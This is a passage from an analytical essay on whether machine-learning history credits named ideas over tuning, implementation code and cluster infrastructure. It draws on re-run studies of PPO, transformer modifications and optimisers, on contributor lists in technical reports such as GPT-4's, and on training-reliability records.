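People normally used PPO with the extra code and TRPO without it. In that comparison, PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When TRPO has the extra code too, PPO keeps about half of its lead on Walker2d (242 points) and a tenth on Hopper (47 points), while TRPO leads by 224 points on Humanoid.

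The comparison slightly favored TRPO, because the team searched for its best combination of extra code and added a new adjustment schedule, while PPO used the standard combination. The policy networks were also small, with only two layers of 64 units. Reward doesn't measure PPO's other advantage, which is that its updates take less computation. PPO may deserve its popularity because it is easier to run, even if clipping added little to the scores.

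Without clipping, PPO scored clearly worse on Walker2d, slightly worse on Hopper and about the same on Humanoid. Yet *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises the experiment as finding that PPO performs "indistinguishably" without clipping. A history that relied on such exaggerated debunkings would give clipping too little credit.

The extra code also changed how the method worked. At the start of each update the old and new policies are identical, so $r$ equals one and clipping has no effect on the first step. How far the policy then moves depends on how the program carries out the optimisation. In the Humanoid runs, the distance between successive policies rose throughout training without the extra code, but with it the distance peaked halfway and then fell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that "the implementation is part of the algorithm", which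 would mean that the PPO paper did not fully describe the method that made PPO famous.

### Transformer modifications in shared code

PPO is one method, and Engstrom and colleagues may have picked an unusual case. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) provides a broader test. A Google team rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one codebase. The standard model had 223 million parameters and trained on about 34 billion tokens of web text. The team then tested each version on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and trained it separately for English–German translation.

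Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did help fell mainly into three groups. Some were small, such as SwiGLU and GeGLU, which alter one function inside each layer. Others added parameters or made the model slower. The rest had been developed in the same codebase the team was using.

That last group suggests that a method may work best in the codebase where its inventors tuned it. Fedus and colleagues conjecture that improvements may depend strongly on implementation details. Another explanation is that the same people produced both good code and good ideas. Noam Shazeer, for instance, co-wrote the transformer paper, proposed SwiGLU and worked on this study. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the team did not repeat it in a second codebase.

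The team used the same hyperparameters for nearly every version because it reasoned that a useful change should not need its own tuning. To see how much this mattered, it tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat the first attempt. The best reduced the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.40 to 2.265, but the standard transformer had reached 2.182 at the same point. Faulty reimplementation could also explain poor results, so the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code. All six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

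Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer methods and larger models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026), they trained 19 modified versions and a baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, each on about 23 billion tokens. They measured average accuracy on 12 tests and trained the baseline three times to see how much scores varied by chance. Six versions scored above the range of chance variation, six below it, and seven within it. After a correction for making 19 comparisons, only two gains remained significant, each less than one percentage point.

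Training with one of the two, HybridNorm, then broke down at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts, within a narrow range of steps. The other 3-billion-parameter results are more favorable to the modifications than the paper's title suggests. All seven promising versions that completed training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They were compared with a single baseline run, so if that run was poor, it could have inflated all seven gains. But even the smallest gain is more than four times the baseline's run-to-run variation at 1.2 billion parameters. That is some evidence of real, if modest, benefits, at least among methods the team chose because they had looked promising at the smaller size.

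Zhao and colleagues ran most versions only once and tuned none of them individually. They also tested only a reduced form of HyperConnections, which adds extra paths between layers, because their shared codebase could not support the full version. Using a common codebase removes one source of unfairness, but it can put methods it doesn't fully support at a disadvantage.

The two studies show that many named modifications contributed little outside their original setting. Most of these modifications never became famous, so the studies do not show that the published history went badly wrong. SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, which both did well in the 2021 tests, are now part of the standard design that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline.

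### Claimed and measured speed-ups

Optimisers, the rules that turn each batch's errors into changes to the parameters, provide another test because claims about them are easy to check. AdamW has long been the usual choice for language models, although papers have repeatedly reported alternatives that train 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimiser separately, changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping the best value, until no change helped. This would have taken too much compute at 1.2 billion parameters, so there they predicted good values from the earlier results and tested only a few optimisers. They trained the models on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of text, which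 is about 20 tokens per parameter.

To measure a speed-up, they fitted a curve that predicted AdamW's loss from the amount of training text $D$:

$$\hat L(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + \beta.$$

They then used the curve to find how much text AdamW would need to match another optimiser's loss. A speed-up of 1.4 means AdamW would need 40 per cent more text.

No alternative optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best, including Muon (2024), were about 1.3 times as fast on most of the smaller models, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. In the largest training runs at that size, the Muon model did no better than the AdamW model on downstream tests, averaging 66.98 per cent against 67.15.

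Weak baselines account for much of the gap between claimed and measured speedups. Several papers had tested against AdamW with a learning rate taken from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that tuning this one value for a model of 100 million parameters made AdamW nearly twice as fast, a gain as large as many inventors had claimed for their new methods. The Soap paper, which had tuned its baseline independently, claimed a 1.4-times speedup and came closest to the measured figure.

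Sophia is an optimiser that was claimed to be twice as fast as AdamW, and its developers did tune AdamW's learning rate. But their data loader did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate unusually low. With properly shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters. The paper credited an idea for a gain that apparently came from a flaw in the data pipeline, which is infrastructure.

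Even careful studies can disagree. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar comparison in the same year and ranked two other optimisers, AdEMAMix and Mars, above Muon. Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size largely explains the difference. Their 128 Google chips worked efficiently only with batches of at least 400,000 tokens, whereas Semenov's team, which apparently used one to eight Nvidia GPUs for most of its work, did its most thorough tuning with batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer. If Wen and colleagues are right, each laboratory's hardware helped determine which optimisers it ranked highest.

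*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again measures a gain of about 10 per cent for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but reports 20 to 30 per cent for a new variant, MuonH, with a gap that grows as training continues. MuonH also finished with a lower loss than AdamW on a model of 8 billion parameters. The researchers chose the hyperparameters for that comparison by hand, so it lacks the safeguard that made the original study persuasive, but it is still evidence that not every optimiser's advantage disappears with scale.

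The result can also depend on the stage of training at which optimisers are compared. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared models after fine-tuning, a further round of training for particular tasks. Beyond a certain amount of initial training data, the AdamW models outperformed the Muon models, and this reversal came at a lower ratio of data to parameters for larger models. An optimiser that does better in its inventors' published comparison can therefore do worse in one that matters more to users.

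Unequal tuning also occurs outside language models. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) concludes that the published baselines for a collection of physics simulations cannot support comparisons between architectures, because some models received little or no tuning of their own. Until researchers put equal effort into tuning each model, a better score shows only that one procedure beat another.

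### Whether the transformer passed the same test

Defenders of named ideas can object that most of these studies examine minor changes. A history of the field will include the transformer, but it has no reason to mention Softpick or LayerScale, two of the modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested. Successful ideas also tend to become the baseline, so studies of proposed replacements mostly test unproven ideas. A high failure rate among those is weak evidence about the few ideas that everyone adopted.

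The experiments by Fedus and colleagues give this objection some support, because they included replacements for self-attention. The standard transformer finished its initial training with a loss of 1.838. Two versions that used convolution, which combines each token with its neighbours, finished at 1.989 and 2.047. Three versions of the Synthesizer, which sets attention weights without comparing tokens with one another, finished between 1.962 and 2.009. When the team added ordinary attention back to the Synthesizer, its loss fell to about that of the standard transformer.

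The results were different on translation, the transformer's original task. The three Synthesizers scored 26.42 to 26.63 BLEU, against 26.62 for the standard model, so comparing tokens with one another seems to have added almost nothing. The convolutional versions did worse, one of them much worse. The transformer also had an advantage, because the team took the training settings from an earlier transformer.

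Melis and colleagues give a more general reason to trust the largest advances. When deep networks first replaced shallower language models, they write, the improvements were big enough to support firm conclusions even with poorly controlled tuning. Careful re-runs became necessary later, when researchers were comparing designs that differed only slightly. By this reasoning, equal engineering should erase many small advances but not the major ones.

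The transformer's original advantage may not have been of this kind. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, an updated recurrent network beat the transformer. If that result is right, the transformer's early success was not due to a translation quality that recurrent networks could not match. A stronger argument for the transformer is that it makes better use of parallel hardware, because it can process all the tokens in a training text at once, while a recurrent network has to process them in order. Gundlach and colleagues have used their own ablations to study the separate question of whether the transformer's lead also widens with scale. Comparisons of final quality at a single small size cannot settle either point.

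### Tuning is not cluster infrastructure

These re-runs show that papers often credit ideas for gains that came from tuning and code. Most of this hidden work consists of choices about learning rates, starting weights and reward scaling, which change what a model learns. Researchers usually make these choices and could describe them in a longer methods section, so the re-runs don't show that the missing credit belongs to infrastructure. Engstrom and colleagues distinguish their code-level optimisations from a choice between PyTorch and TensorFlow, because the optimisations deliberately alter how the training algorithm operates.

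Cluster infrastructure mostly affects how quickly, cheaply and reliably a training run finishes, and good infrastructure may leave the finished model almost unchanged. When Zhao and colleagues retrained their baseline on Nvidia A100s instead of their usual chips, its average score changed from 0.4820 to 0.4821. This is reassuring for their comparison, but it also means that the engineers who made either machine work would get no credit in a test of model quality.

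Re-runs also hide what infrastructure contributes, because researchers give both methods the same software and hardware to make the comparison fair. Whatever these add to both scores cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Wen and colleagues also count tokens instead of hours, so their comparison would not show any of the time saved by a faster kernel.

Comparing methods at equal training time instead of equal data can reverse a result. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two language models and two image models, starting each pair from the same initial parameters. Muon won all 20 comparisons when both methods had the same amount of data. When both had the same amount of time, Muon still led on images, but AdamW led on language because the standard Muon code spent more than half of the training time on the optimiser itself. Wen and colleagues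 cite earlier work in which a better implementation reduced such overhead to below 10 per cent. Whether Muon is the better method for language models may therefore depend on whether someone writes faster code for it, which is infrastructure work.

Fedus and colleagues found a similar case in product key memory, a way of adding parameters that a model uses selectively. It lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.798 and should have needed only slightly more arithmetic than the standard transformer. But an inefficient implementation required about 35 times as many operations, and training ran at one-fourteenth of the speed. A team that judged the idea by that implementation would have rejected it.

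Both examples concern software for a single method, and neither involves running a large cluster. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* used one accelerator and left distributed training out of its scope. Zhao and colleagues trained their largest models for about three days on two machines with eight chips each. At that size, hardware failures are a nuisance because a team can start again. On thousands of chips over several months, whether a team finishes the model may depend on how well it recovers from failures.

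Small re-runs also may not show which ideas matter at the frontier. HybridNorm looked successful at 1.2 billion parameters but could not complete training at 3 billion, while MuonH's advantage grew with longer training. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has about 671 billion parameters. Testing its infrastructure the same way would require a second full-size run without the software under study, which would be extremely expensive and might never finish.

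## What technical reports and contributor lists show about who did the work

Since 2023 several laboratories have published lists of everyone who worked on a model, sometimes with each person's job, and a few have also published records of what went wrong during training. These documents are a better source on the people who keep thousands of chips working for months than attempts to re-run published methods, which usually involve training small models for a few days.

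### From authors to contributors

The eight people who designed the transformer described it in a conference paper. In 2023, OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and described it in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which ends with a list of 279 people. Google, Nvidia and DeepSeek have since documented major models in technical reports. A company can publish a technical report on the day it releases a model, and no conference limits its length. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by a university team in Abu Dhabi that released six open models, has 134 pages before its list of contributors.

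Academic author lists are usually much shorter, and the order of the names often indicates who did most. Some papers also list the authors' roles. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses CRediT, a standard set of 14 roles that includes software, data curation and resources. None of the 14 is for operating machines, so someone who spent six months replacing faulty machines would have to be listed under another role.

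Company contributor lists include people who would rarely be credited as authors on an academic paper. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on one of its smaller language models, has 12 names under "Legal and Compliance" and nine under "Marketing". A cluster operator has a good chance of appearing in a list of hundreds of people, but being named in one that long brings less recognition.

Citations usually give individuals even less credit. OpenAI asks readers to cite its report as "OpenAI (2023)", which names nobody. Other reports list people alphabetically, so the first name in a citation may not belong to the person who did the most work. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 people alphabetically and then lists roles, and the first person named appears under none of the roles.

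### Infrastructure in the GPT-4 list

OpenAI divided its GPT-4 contributors into seven groups: pre-training (the initial training on a large body of text), long context, vision, reinforcement learning and alignment, evaluation and analysis, deployment, and additional contributions. Each of the first six groups starts with "core contributors", most of whom have an individual title. Another 61 lists cover particular kinds of work, including "Compute cluster scaling", "Training run babysitting", "Refusals" and "Legal".

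This count of infrastructure roles includes every list whose heading refers to the machines or to the software for training or serving the model. Each person counts once, even if they appear in several lists. Ten lists qualify. Pre-training and vision each have three, for cluster scaling, distributed training and hardware correctness. The other four cover long-context kernels, inference infrastructure, reliability engineering and deployment compute.

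| Lists | People |
|---|---|
| Cluster scaling, distributed training, hardware correctness, kernels | 34 |
| Inference infrastructure, reliability engineering, deployment compute | 23 |
| All ten lists, without double counting | 55 |
| The ten lists plus "training run babysitting" | 65 |
| The ten lists plus all lists for data work | 126 |

By this rule, 55 of the 279 people, or 20 per cent, did infrastructure work. The lists closest to the work that produces named ideas are those for optimisation and architecture, vision architecture, and long-context research. They contain 28 people between them, five of whom are also among the 55.

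Babysitting a training run is hard to classify. Restarting the run after a crash is infrastructure work, but the people watching it may also decide to change the learning rate, which is not. Of the 28 people on the two babysitting lists, 18 are already among the 55.

Including everyone who worked on data would make a much bigger difference, raising the infrastructure share to 45 per cent, more than double the narrow figure. Data pipelines are infrastructure, and OpenAI lists 25 people under "Data infrastructure", but its other data lists mix pipelines with different tasks. Two of the 36 people who worked on pre-training data, Che Chang and Sheila Dunning, also appear under "Legal", so they may have dealt with licences rather than software.

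Smaller cases could change the totals slightly. The totals exclude "model-graded evaluation infrastructure" because it is software for testing a model. They also exclude system administration and compute allocation, which OpenAI lists as support for the company. The list also gives some people's names in two forms.

The titles of the core contributors to pre-training are more revealing than the headcount. At least ten of the 18 are infrastructure titles:

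- supercomputing lead
- infrastructure lead
- throughput lead
- infrastructure usability co-lead (two people)
- uptime and stability lead
- software correctness lead
- hardware correctness lead
- Triton lead (Triton is a language for writing GPU programs)
- model distribution, systems and networking lead

Of the other eight people, five led or managed optimisation or architecture, one was the execution lead, and two were responsible for datasets. OpenAI therefore gave infrastructure more than half of the most prominent places in the part of the project that produced the underlying model. This list gives a historian little reason to conclude that a few theorists built GPT-4.

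The true share of infrastructure workers was probably higher, because OpenAI did not own all the machinery. It thanks Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, for "infrastructure design and management", but does not name the engineers involved.

OpenAI also credits infrastructure in the main text. It describes a "core component" of the project as developing infrastructure and optimisation methods that behave predictably at different scales. A company cannot afford to train a model of that size repeatedly to find the best settings, so it needs to know in advance how a large run will turn out. OpenAI trained smaller models using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted the curve

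$$L(C) = aC^b + c,$$

where $L$ is the final loss, $C$ is the training compute and $c$ is a level of loss that more compute cannot remove. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code, and the team made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results.

Such a prediction works only if the software behaves the same way on small and large clusters. A bug that appears only with thousands of GPUs could make the large model deviate from the prediction. But since OpenAI withheld details of the hardware, architecture and training method, outsiders cannot tell how much of the success came from infrastructure and how much from choosing good optimisation settings.

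### Later lists with named roles

Recent reports with named roles come from much smaller teams. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Nakamura, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 contributors to a Japanese project. The three who set up the infrastructure also worked on the model's architecture and pre-training method. One of the three, Takashi Kodama, appears under 10 of the 11 roles. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 people who worked on a South Korean model, two of them under "HPC Infrastructure" (high-performance computing).

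| Report | People named | Training and serving systems | Including data work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | 279 | 55 (20%) | 126 (45%) |
| *A.X K2 Technical Report* | 43 | 2 (5%) | 22 (51%) |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | 17 | 3 (18%) | 10 (59%) |

People working on training and serving systems make up 5 to 20 per cent of the names on the three contributor lists. Including data work brings each share fairly close to half. The low figure for A.X K2 may understate its systems work, because another 18 people appear under "Model Engineering", which could include distributed training, and any outside company that ran the cluster would not be on the list.

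Even the newest lists differ in what they call infrastructure. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Lialikova, Taekina and colleagues, November 2026) lists three people under "Inference Infrastructure" and eight under "Model Architecture". Cao and colleagues also list three people under "Infrastructure", none of whom has any other role, but they put five more under "Inference and Deployment". Counting those five would raise the infrastructure share from 11 to 30 per cent.

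In some teams, the same people design the model and work on the infrastructure. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Lübbering, Rutmann et al., 2026) lists four people for model architecture and training methodology. The same four also tuned the connections between machines, scaled the training software and did "emergency debugging". If the model became famous for its architecture, they would still receive credit, but readers might never hear about the debugging. In a project like this, crediting ideas over infrastructure distorts the record of what people did more than it deprives any of them of credit.

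At OpenAI, by contrast, most infrastructure workers had no part in architecture research. Of the 55 people on the ten infrastructure lists, 50 do not appear on the lists for optimisation, architecture or long-context research. These workers have more to lose if later histories mention only the ideas.

### Lists that leave out roles

Other companies publish names without saying who did what. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on Google's open models, lists contributors alphabetically, as does Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026). The name Irwan Bello appears under data infrastructure in the GPT-4 list but without a role in the Beam list.

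Two reports from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), list technical staff under the single heading "Research & Engineering", in alphabetical order of first name. An asterisk marks people who have left, but nothing distinguishes someone who designed the attention mechanism from someone who wrote its kernels, perhaps because the team sees no firm boundary between the jobs. DeepSeek is open about its infrastructure, and in February 2025 it released some of its own code for matrix multiplication and for communication between GPUs, but its contributor lists cannot show how many people such work requires.

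OpenAI has moved away from describing jobs in its contributor lists. The list for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, had separate headings for cluster scaling, hardware correctness and babysitting. For o1, a later model trained to reason at length before answering, OpenAI grouped most technical staff by seniority, as "Foundational Contributors", "Core Contributors" or "Contributors", all under "Reasoning Research". The only heading that mentions infrastructure is "Safety Infrastructure", with 17 names.

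Some of the people who worked on infrastructure for GPT-4 also appear in the o1 credits. Oleg Boiko, who worked on cluster scaling and hardware correctness for GPT-4, is a core contributor to o1. Nikolas Tezak and Felipe Petroski Such, who both worked on GPT-4 infrastructure, are contributors. They may have changed jobs, or they may have done similar work that the o1 list classes as research. Someone who applied the GPT-4 counting rule to the o1 list would find almost no infrastructure work on training or serving and might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had stopped needing it.

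*OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a Weights & Biases summary of a discussion among OpenAI staff, reports that OpenAI had to rethink nearly every stage of its training system for GPT-4.5, including how it coordinated its computers. The summary is second-hand, and Weights & Biases sells software for tracking training runs, so it has an interest in presenting such systems as important.

Nvidia's headings have also changed. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) had separate headings for pre-training software and infrastructure. Four months later, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) listed about 50 people under the single heading "Systems, Data and Infrastructure". They include Negar Habibi and Qing Miao, who appeared under "Project Management" in *Nemotron 3 Nano*. Differences between these reports' totals would therefore reflect changes in how Nvidia sorts its staff as well as changes in the work.

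### What happens during a large run

Contributor lists give people's jobs but not what those jobs involve. Meta released much better evidence with OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters that it made available to researchers in 2022. It also published its code and the logbook its engineers kept while training the model on 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs.

According to Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, each GPU performed about 147 trillion useful operations per second, 17 per cent more than Nvidia's researchers had reported on similar hardware. The GPUs were A100s, which can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second at the precision normally used for training, so each ran at about 47 per cent of its peak. Meta attributes this speed to its own software for dividing a model among GPUs, combined with a technique from Nvidia's Megatron-LM.

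That figure applies only to the time when the job was running. In *OPT-175B*, Lockwood uses the logbook to put uptime between 51.7 and 58.9 per cent. Multiplying the two figures gives an average of 24 to 28 per cent of peak capacity over the whole period. Preventing the interruptions would have shortened the project far more than another 17 per cent improvement in speed.

Meta also says it trained OPT-175B with one-seventh the carbon footprint of GPT-3, a model of the same size, and attributes this to the same software. Companies can exaggerate the effect of infrastructure as well as ideas, and Meta probably does so here. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on an older generation of GPUs, and emissions also depend on where the electricity comes from.

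Even this unusually open record doesn't name the company that supplied the computers. Lockwood notes that the logbook refers to it only as the "cloud" or "CSP" (cloud service provider). A related logbook uses "azure" in the names of the same tools, which suggests that the company was Microsoft. If so, Microsoft's engineers helped run OPT-175B as well as GPT-4, and neither project's documents name them.

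*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a much larger system. HSDP divides a model among the GPUs in a group, and each group trains on different data. On a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, the team recorded an average of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78 per cent of them from hardware. If each server held eight GPUs, as is common, the job ran on about 4,000 servers and was interrupted about nine times a day. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted roughly every 50 minutes.

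The job nevertheless spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on effective training, so its nine interruptions a day took up at most 72 minutes, or about eight minutes each. Automatic recovery kept many of them short. Without it, they could have made the cluster almost useless.

A faulty chip can produce wrong numbers without stopping the job, which may damage the model before anyone notices. To find such chips, the team ran training steps on one server at a time, using the same data and operations that always give the same result for the same input. A healthy server should produce an equivalent model on every run, so one that doesn't is suspect. The team also traced a growing number of storage failures to a firmware bug in its solid-state drives. The job depended on fixing this bug, though few people would call the fix a contribution to machine learning.

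Effective training time appears to have risen from about 55 per cent for OPT-175B to 96 per cent on a job with 32 times as many GPUs. The two teams may have measured lost time differently, and Meta was new to this kind of work and apparently rented its computers. The improvement is still large, though measures of algorithmic progress would not include it.

Public laboratories have the same problems with failures. AuroraGPT is a project to train language models on a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. In a talk on the project, *Production Pre-Training at Scale*, Foreman, Nichols and colleagues (2026) said that "at scale, failure is the default". They described recovery at the level of the whole job, a single machine and a single process. They also complained of a "fork tax", the effort of keeping their own modified copy of a program up to date while its original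 developers change it.

*Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of teaching slides from Argonne National Laboratory, presents similar lessons from real runs for people who know supercomputers but not language models. The slides and the talk are probably more useful to a new cluster operator than most conference papers, but researchers seldom cite such material.

### What these documents emphasise and what others cite

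*K2-Horizon* shows how much of a report infrastructure can fill when developers choose to document it. Two chapters on data, mostly about the pipelines that collected, generated and checked it, fill 69 of the 134 pages before the contributor list. Reinforcement learning software takes about three pages, and inference and deployment take another three. The team also released 17 code repositories and the logs of 58 training runs.

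The abstract, by contrast, summarizes the models, then introduces Mixture-of-Value Attention (MoVA), a change to the attention mechanism, and Uno, an addition that makes text generation up to 2.2 times faster. The pipelines come later, although the team calls them "the part of model development that open releases most rarely disclose". The training software also has names, xLLM and RL360, so other researchers could cite it.

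The project's chart of training times excludes the periods between stages, when the team prepared data, ran small experiments or waited for machines. Readers therefore cannot use it to calculate how much of the project's total time went into training, the way Lockwood did for OPT-175B.

*K2-Horizon* is too recent to have many citations, but older infrastructure work suggests how it may be cited. OpenAI cites the OPT-175B paper once in the main text of the GPT-4 report, in a block of 34 references about interest and progress in language models. The same block contains the FlashAttention paper and a 2017 document on GPU kernels by three OpenAI researchers. Anyone counting citations would record one for each without learning whether OpenAI had used Meta's operating experience or either set of kernels.

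*K2-Horizon* cites GShard, a 2021 paper by Lepikhin and colleagues, as a source for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The GShard paper also presented software for dividing a large model automatically among thousands of chips. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, cites the OPT-175B documents for their reliability data. So one reader may cite this kind of document for its information on infrastructure, and another as an example of a model or method.

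Three citing documents are far too few to establish a pattern. A proper test would require a random sample of perhaps 200 papers that cite a report with a long infrastructure chapter, and a record of whether each cites it for the model, a method, a benchmark score or the infrastructure. If the chapter filled a quarter of the pages but drew only 2 per cent of the citations, that would suggest later researchers were ignoring it, but not that they undervalued it, because most do not run large clusters and have no use for the details.

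### Headcount and contribution

A headcount gives the same weight to someone who led a project for two years and someone who helped for a week. The GPT-4 list has one name under "Long context kernels", Phil Tillet, and seven under "Long context research". These counts don't show that the research was seven times as important, or that the seven researchers could have done without the kernels.

Role titles can also mislead. Jakub Pachocki was the overall lead and optimisation lead for GPT-4's pre-training, and Szymon Sidor was the optimisation vice lead. Both are also listed under distributed training infrastructure, so the headcount includes them, but anyone who counted only titles would classify them as optimisation researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes in *Jakub and Szymon* that the two "built much of the infrastructure" behind many of OpenAI's discoveries and have not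 received enough public credit. He was praising his own employees, but he also knew what they had done.

A large infrastructure team may be a sign of technical problems. A company with unreliable machines needs more people to keep its training runs going than one with reliable machines. If better software later lets five people do the work of 20, the infrastructure has improved, even though the people working on it make up a smaller share of the contributor list.

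The company also decides who appears and under what heading. OpenAI's contributor list for GPT-4 has one person, David Farhi, under "Authorship & credit attribution". He managed the optimisation team and so knew the work, but no outside reviewer checked the result. Long lists can help a company reward and keep its staff. Lists that include people's roles may also help competitors recruit them, which would be a reason to remove the roles.

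The laboratories that publish operating records may not be typical either. *Revisiting reliability in large-scale machine learning research clusters*, a later Meta study, describes checking the health of each machine every five minutes and passing the results directly to the job scheduler. Lockwood praises Meta's openness but points out that this is easier for a company that employs both the researchers and the data-centre staff. A laboratory that rents its computers may have worse reliability, and much of the evidence about it may belong to the company that owns them.

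## What laboratories stopped publishing after 2020

Laboratories used to release more of this evidence themselves. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI listed the number of layers, batch size and learning rate for each of the eight models. It also gave the training compute for each model and the share of the training text that came from each source. Other researchers reused these details, including the learning rate, which later weakened the baselines that several new optimisers were compared against.

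In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to give any details of the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models.

The details OpenAI withheld from the GPT-4 report cover both ideas and infrastructure. Most named ideas come from architecture and training methods, while hardware and compute are infrastructure, and building a dataset involves some of each. Readers lost more information about ideas, because OpenAI had never published much about infrastructure. The GPT-3 paper gave little more than the type of GPU and the fact that Microsoft had provided the cluster. It did not describe how often machines failed or how the team recovered. The GPT-4 report is more informative in one respect, since its contributor list shows how many people worked on infrastructure.

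### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind kept publishing papers but tightened its control over them. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the company wanted to keep competitors from benefiting from its research. Scientists found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in products or reveal commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to the wider field.

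The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, as The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) noted that week. Their accounts can describe the policy convincingly, but they don't show how many papers it delayed or stopped.

A six-month delay in publishing a paper matters little to a historian writing ten years later, but it can affect credit because another team may publish the same method first under a different name. A refusal to publish does more damage, because the method then enters the record only if someone else discovers it or a former employee describes it.

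These rules apply to papers, so they mostly restrict the publication of ideas. An engineer who keeps a cluster running and never drafts a paper has nothing for reviewers to hold back. The rules could still keep infrastructure work unpublished if managers decided that a paper on training software was too valuable to release.

DeepMind is probably not unusual. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* says that companies in general are withholding research they might once have shared, and argues that this has slowed the exchange of ideas.

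### Industry papers at conferences

If companies publish less, their share of conference papers ought to fall. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined 56,800 papers published from 2014 to 2024 at five leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML. They used a language model to read each paper and record whether any author worked in industry and whether the paper documented seven things that help other people repeat an experiment, such as its code, data and hardware. They checked a random sample of 160 papers by hand and found that the model had classified author affiliation correctly in about 96 per cent.

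The share of experimental papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably. Companies may not have published fewer papers, because the total accepted by the five conferences grew from 6,616 in 2021 to 12,026 in 2024. Industry's share would have had to drop by about 45 per cent before its number of papers fell. The decline seems to have begun before OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, and well before DeepMind's embargo. Rapid growth in academic research could explain part of the decline.

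The proportion of experimental papers that shared their code and used open data rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024. Until 2017, academic papers usually documented more than papers with industry authors, but from 2018 industry papers documented slightly more. Over the whole period, the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic research, with code and data that no longer give the company an advantage. If so, industry papers may look more open partly because companies have stopped submitting their most valuable work. Measures of openness exclude unpublished papers, so they can rise while companies become more secretive.

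Reporting of hardware improved most sharply. In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a checklist of details that authors should report. Before then, the share of papers specifying their hardware across all five conferences rose by 0.51 percentage points a year. Afterwards it rose by 7.58 points a year, or about 38 points in total by 2024. NeurIPS accounted for much of the increase, but hardware was the only one of the seven items for which reporting improved faster at every conference after that conference introduced its own checklist or guideline.

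This is less encouraging for infrastructure than it looks, because the test is easy to pass. A paper only has to describe the hardware used, so stating that the team trained on eight A100s would probably be enough. The paper does not have to give the utilisation, the number of failures or the software that connected the machines. Naming software packages with their version numbers takes more effort, and the share of papers that did so rose by only 1.1 percentage points a year after 2019.

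The sample also leaves out systems conferences and companies' technical reports, where accounts of large clusters are most likely to appear. The study is good evidence that ordinary conference papers have become easier to reproduce, but readers can learn little from it about whether frontier laboratories now reveal more or less of their infrastructure.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a similar peak when they looked at funding instead of employment. They studied 49,811 papers from ten conferences, using a database that takes funding information mainly from papers' acknowledgements. The industry-funded share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022, when the data end. This method probably misses many company researchers, who may see no reason to thank their own employer for funding. The sample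 also excludes NeurIPS, because the database did not cover it.

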